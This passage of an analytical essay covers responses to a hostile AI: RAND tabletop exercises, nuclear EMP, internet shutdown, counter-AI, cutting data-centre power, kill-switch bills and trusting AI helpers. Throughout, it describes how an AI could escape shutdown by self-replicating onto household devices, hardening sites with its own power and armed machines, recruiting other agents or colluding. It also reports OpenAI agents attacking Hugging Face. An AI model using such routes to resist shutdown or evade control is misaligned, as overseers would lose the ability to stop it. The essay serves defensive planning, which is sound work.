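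In two of the runs, players also discussed what ordinary people should do, but neither group settled the question. Some players wanted a kind of civil defence in which civilians might destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

An exercise like this is good at exposing decisions that officials don't know how to make. It is much worse at showing whether any decision would work, because RAND had written the second half in advance, with the AI already spread around the world no matter what the players did in the first. Many players said an effective response might be nearly impossible, but that judgment was largely about how far the scenario had let the AI spread. A real AI would react to what people did and might make mistakes they could exploit.

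RAND has used the same method for other crises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of an exercise about a virus designed with AI, with 119 participants in total. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. These officials had more government experience than the Robot Insurgency players, but in their scenario criminals were using the AI.

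Players also struggled to work out who was responsible in seven games about unrest over AI from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, which calls this scenario Societal Warfare. Exercises with the same design could easily produce the same difficulty, so I give more weight to a real case, in which OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

In the Societal Warfare scenario, China inflames public anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. The players had trouble telling protest from foreign interference. People who attacked a data centre because they had correctly concluded that its AI was hostile might look just like foreign saboteurs. A government that did not share their conclusion would use its own forces to protect the AI.

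### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, has also studied how people might stop an AI that had spread around the world. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he took this up because people kept suggesting extreme measures without considering whether they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three such measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

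The most destructive countermeasure is to set off nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground by causing sudden high voltages in their wiring. But the pulse is strong over only a small part of the area it reaches. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would also protect much of the equipment. Metal walls without windows, for example, would cut the pulse's strength to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings.

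Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse might still cut off the AI's electricity. But people would also lose the power, communications and computers they needed to keep fighting, while the AI might have shielded robots and backups. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to more machines and coordinating its copies. One approach is to disrupt the system that routes traffic between networks, but the US government would need control of the largest network companies, most of which are probably foreign. Another is to switch off the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This might be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's top level are American and the others are in allied countries. But an AI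 could use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through on satellites and private cables. A successful shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and armies. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

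Vermeer thinks specialised counter-AI is relatively more likely to work, although the idea is highly speculative. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would spread through networks and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Either would probably do people less harm than the other options, unless it got out of control itself. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to beat it, and the restrictions that kept it under control could make it too weak. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power.

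The three measures could easily interfere with one another. A pulse might destroy the data centres the hunter/killer AI runs on, and an internet shutdown would stop that AI from reaching infected machines. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to stop whatever survived from spreading, and using the pulse only as a last resort.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together beforehand. That seems right for the extreme case he considers, in which the AI has probably spread worldwide already and might be able to survive without people to maintain it. An AI that still needed human technicians would be vulnerable if they went on strike. Vermeer also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks these would probably be better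 than an electromagnetic pulse when people know which sites to target.

### Cutting the power

An AI that directed a large force would need a lot of computing power, and most of the world's best chips are in data centres that need electricity, cooling and communications. As long as people run the power grid, they can disconnect a data centre without fighting the machines that guard it. They can also restore the power if they are wrong about the AI, so a government could act on a suspicion, which it could never responsibly do with a nuclear weapon.

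An AI's army might keep fighting for a while after losing its data centres, because drones and robots with their own computers could still follow their last orders. But they would be without the system that planned for them, and many would soon stop if people had also cut the power to their chargers.

Disconnecting an AI is harder when it runs in more than one place. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. People might therefore have to disconnect sites in different countries at nearly the same time, before the AI could copy itself elsewhere.

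An AI might even be able to run without data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices, with no central point to shut off. Both work for Anthropic, and an outside academic quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) cautioned that nobody had independently verified their results.

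Their experiments did not produce a small model that could do this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the only open-weight model that completed the whole copying sequence was far too large for such devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a smaller model on them. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that fast copying would also be easier to detect because each new device would have to receive several gigabytes of data.

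An AI that spread itself this thinly would also be very slow. In one of the experiments, 15 television boxes working together ran a model at 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so a 300-word order would take about 17 minutes to write. ETV Bharat mentions a criminal network that had hijacked more than two million devices at its peak. That many boxes could form about 130,000 such groups, each just as slow. An AI might survive like this for years until it had a chance to return to faster computers, but it could hardly direct a battle while it waited.

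Instead of spreading out, the AI could harden a few sites with armed machines, spare power lines and its own power stations. Backup generators would keep a data centre running only until the fuel ran out, so the AI would also have to protect fuel deliveries. Solar panels and batteries would need no fuel, but a large solar farm is an easy target.

Engineers can shut down an ordinary data centre by refusing to supply it with electricity, but it would take an army to shut down a well-defended one that generates its own. People would see the defences and power supply being added, but they might not be suspicious, because companies have ordinary reasons to want guards and reliable power.

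People also depend on the systems they would have to switch off. Cutting a whole region's power to stop one data centre would also affect hospitals and water pumps. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly withdrawing a model could disrupt businesses. A government whose army had reached what Cotra calls parity would be especially reluctant to switch off its machines. If nobody was willing to cut the power, an AI would have little need to guard its supply.

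The backup systems that the Robot Insurgency players wanted would therefore help a government cut the power itself, as well as limiting the damage from an attack. If hospitals could work without the grid, the government could keep the power off for longer and would be more willing to cut it early. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to a more optimistic RAND paper, points out that stopping a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect people against humans who misused one.

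### Who could order a shutdown

Even when an AI system is easy to shut down, someone has to order the shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a company defying an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November.

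The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. Fines also can't stop copies that have escaped the company's control.

Lawmakers disagree about who should control an AI kill switch. Senator John Kennedy wants companies to control it, not any government, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. A bill that Anthropic supports would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge before halting the release of a dangerous model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Court review is a sensible check on a planned release but may be too slow for agents that are already spreading. Trump's June memo has already ruled out Kennedy's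 approach for models that the armed forces have deployed.

### When people could trust AI help

People would probably have help from AI in doing all this. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players argued that defending against AI cyberattacks would require AI. Most cybersecurity professionals hold a similar view about defending against the harm that freely downloadable models can do, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report.

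How far people could trust this help depends partly on the job. If an AI finds a software flaw or a list of infected machines, engineers can check its work before acting on it, and the main harm from a wrong answer is lost time. They could not do this with a hunter/killer AI fighting another AI at machine speed, or with an AI directing thousands of drones. Success at finding flaws would also be weak evidence of loyalty, because an AI that planned to betray people later would have good reason to do that job well.

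The helper's origin also matters. A copy of the hostile AI would be a poor choice, and so would a model it had helped to train, which could be secretly loyal to it. Models from other developers would be safer. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which an American company's two main rivals are only a month behind it. A government in that position could compare advice from several systems of nearly equal ability. But companies train their models in similar ways, so the systems might share a fault or make a deal with each other.

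A hostile AI might also recruit an AI helper by sending it messages, as some of OpenAI's agents recruited others. People could reduce this risk by giving the helper only the data it needed and no way to reply.

People could trust an AI helper with more if they could still switch it off. To do so, they would have to control the power to its data centres and keep some defences that worked without it. In a losing war they would be tempted to give up both safeguards, because a helper with its own weapons and a protected power supply would be harder for the enemy to stop.
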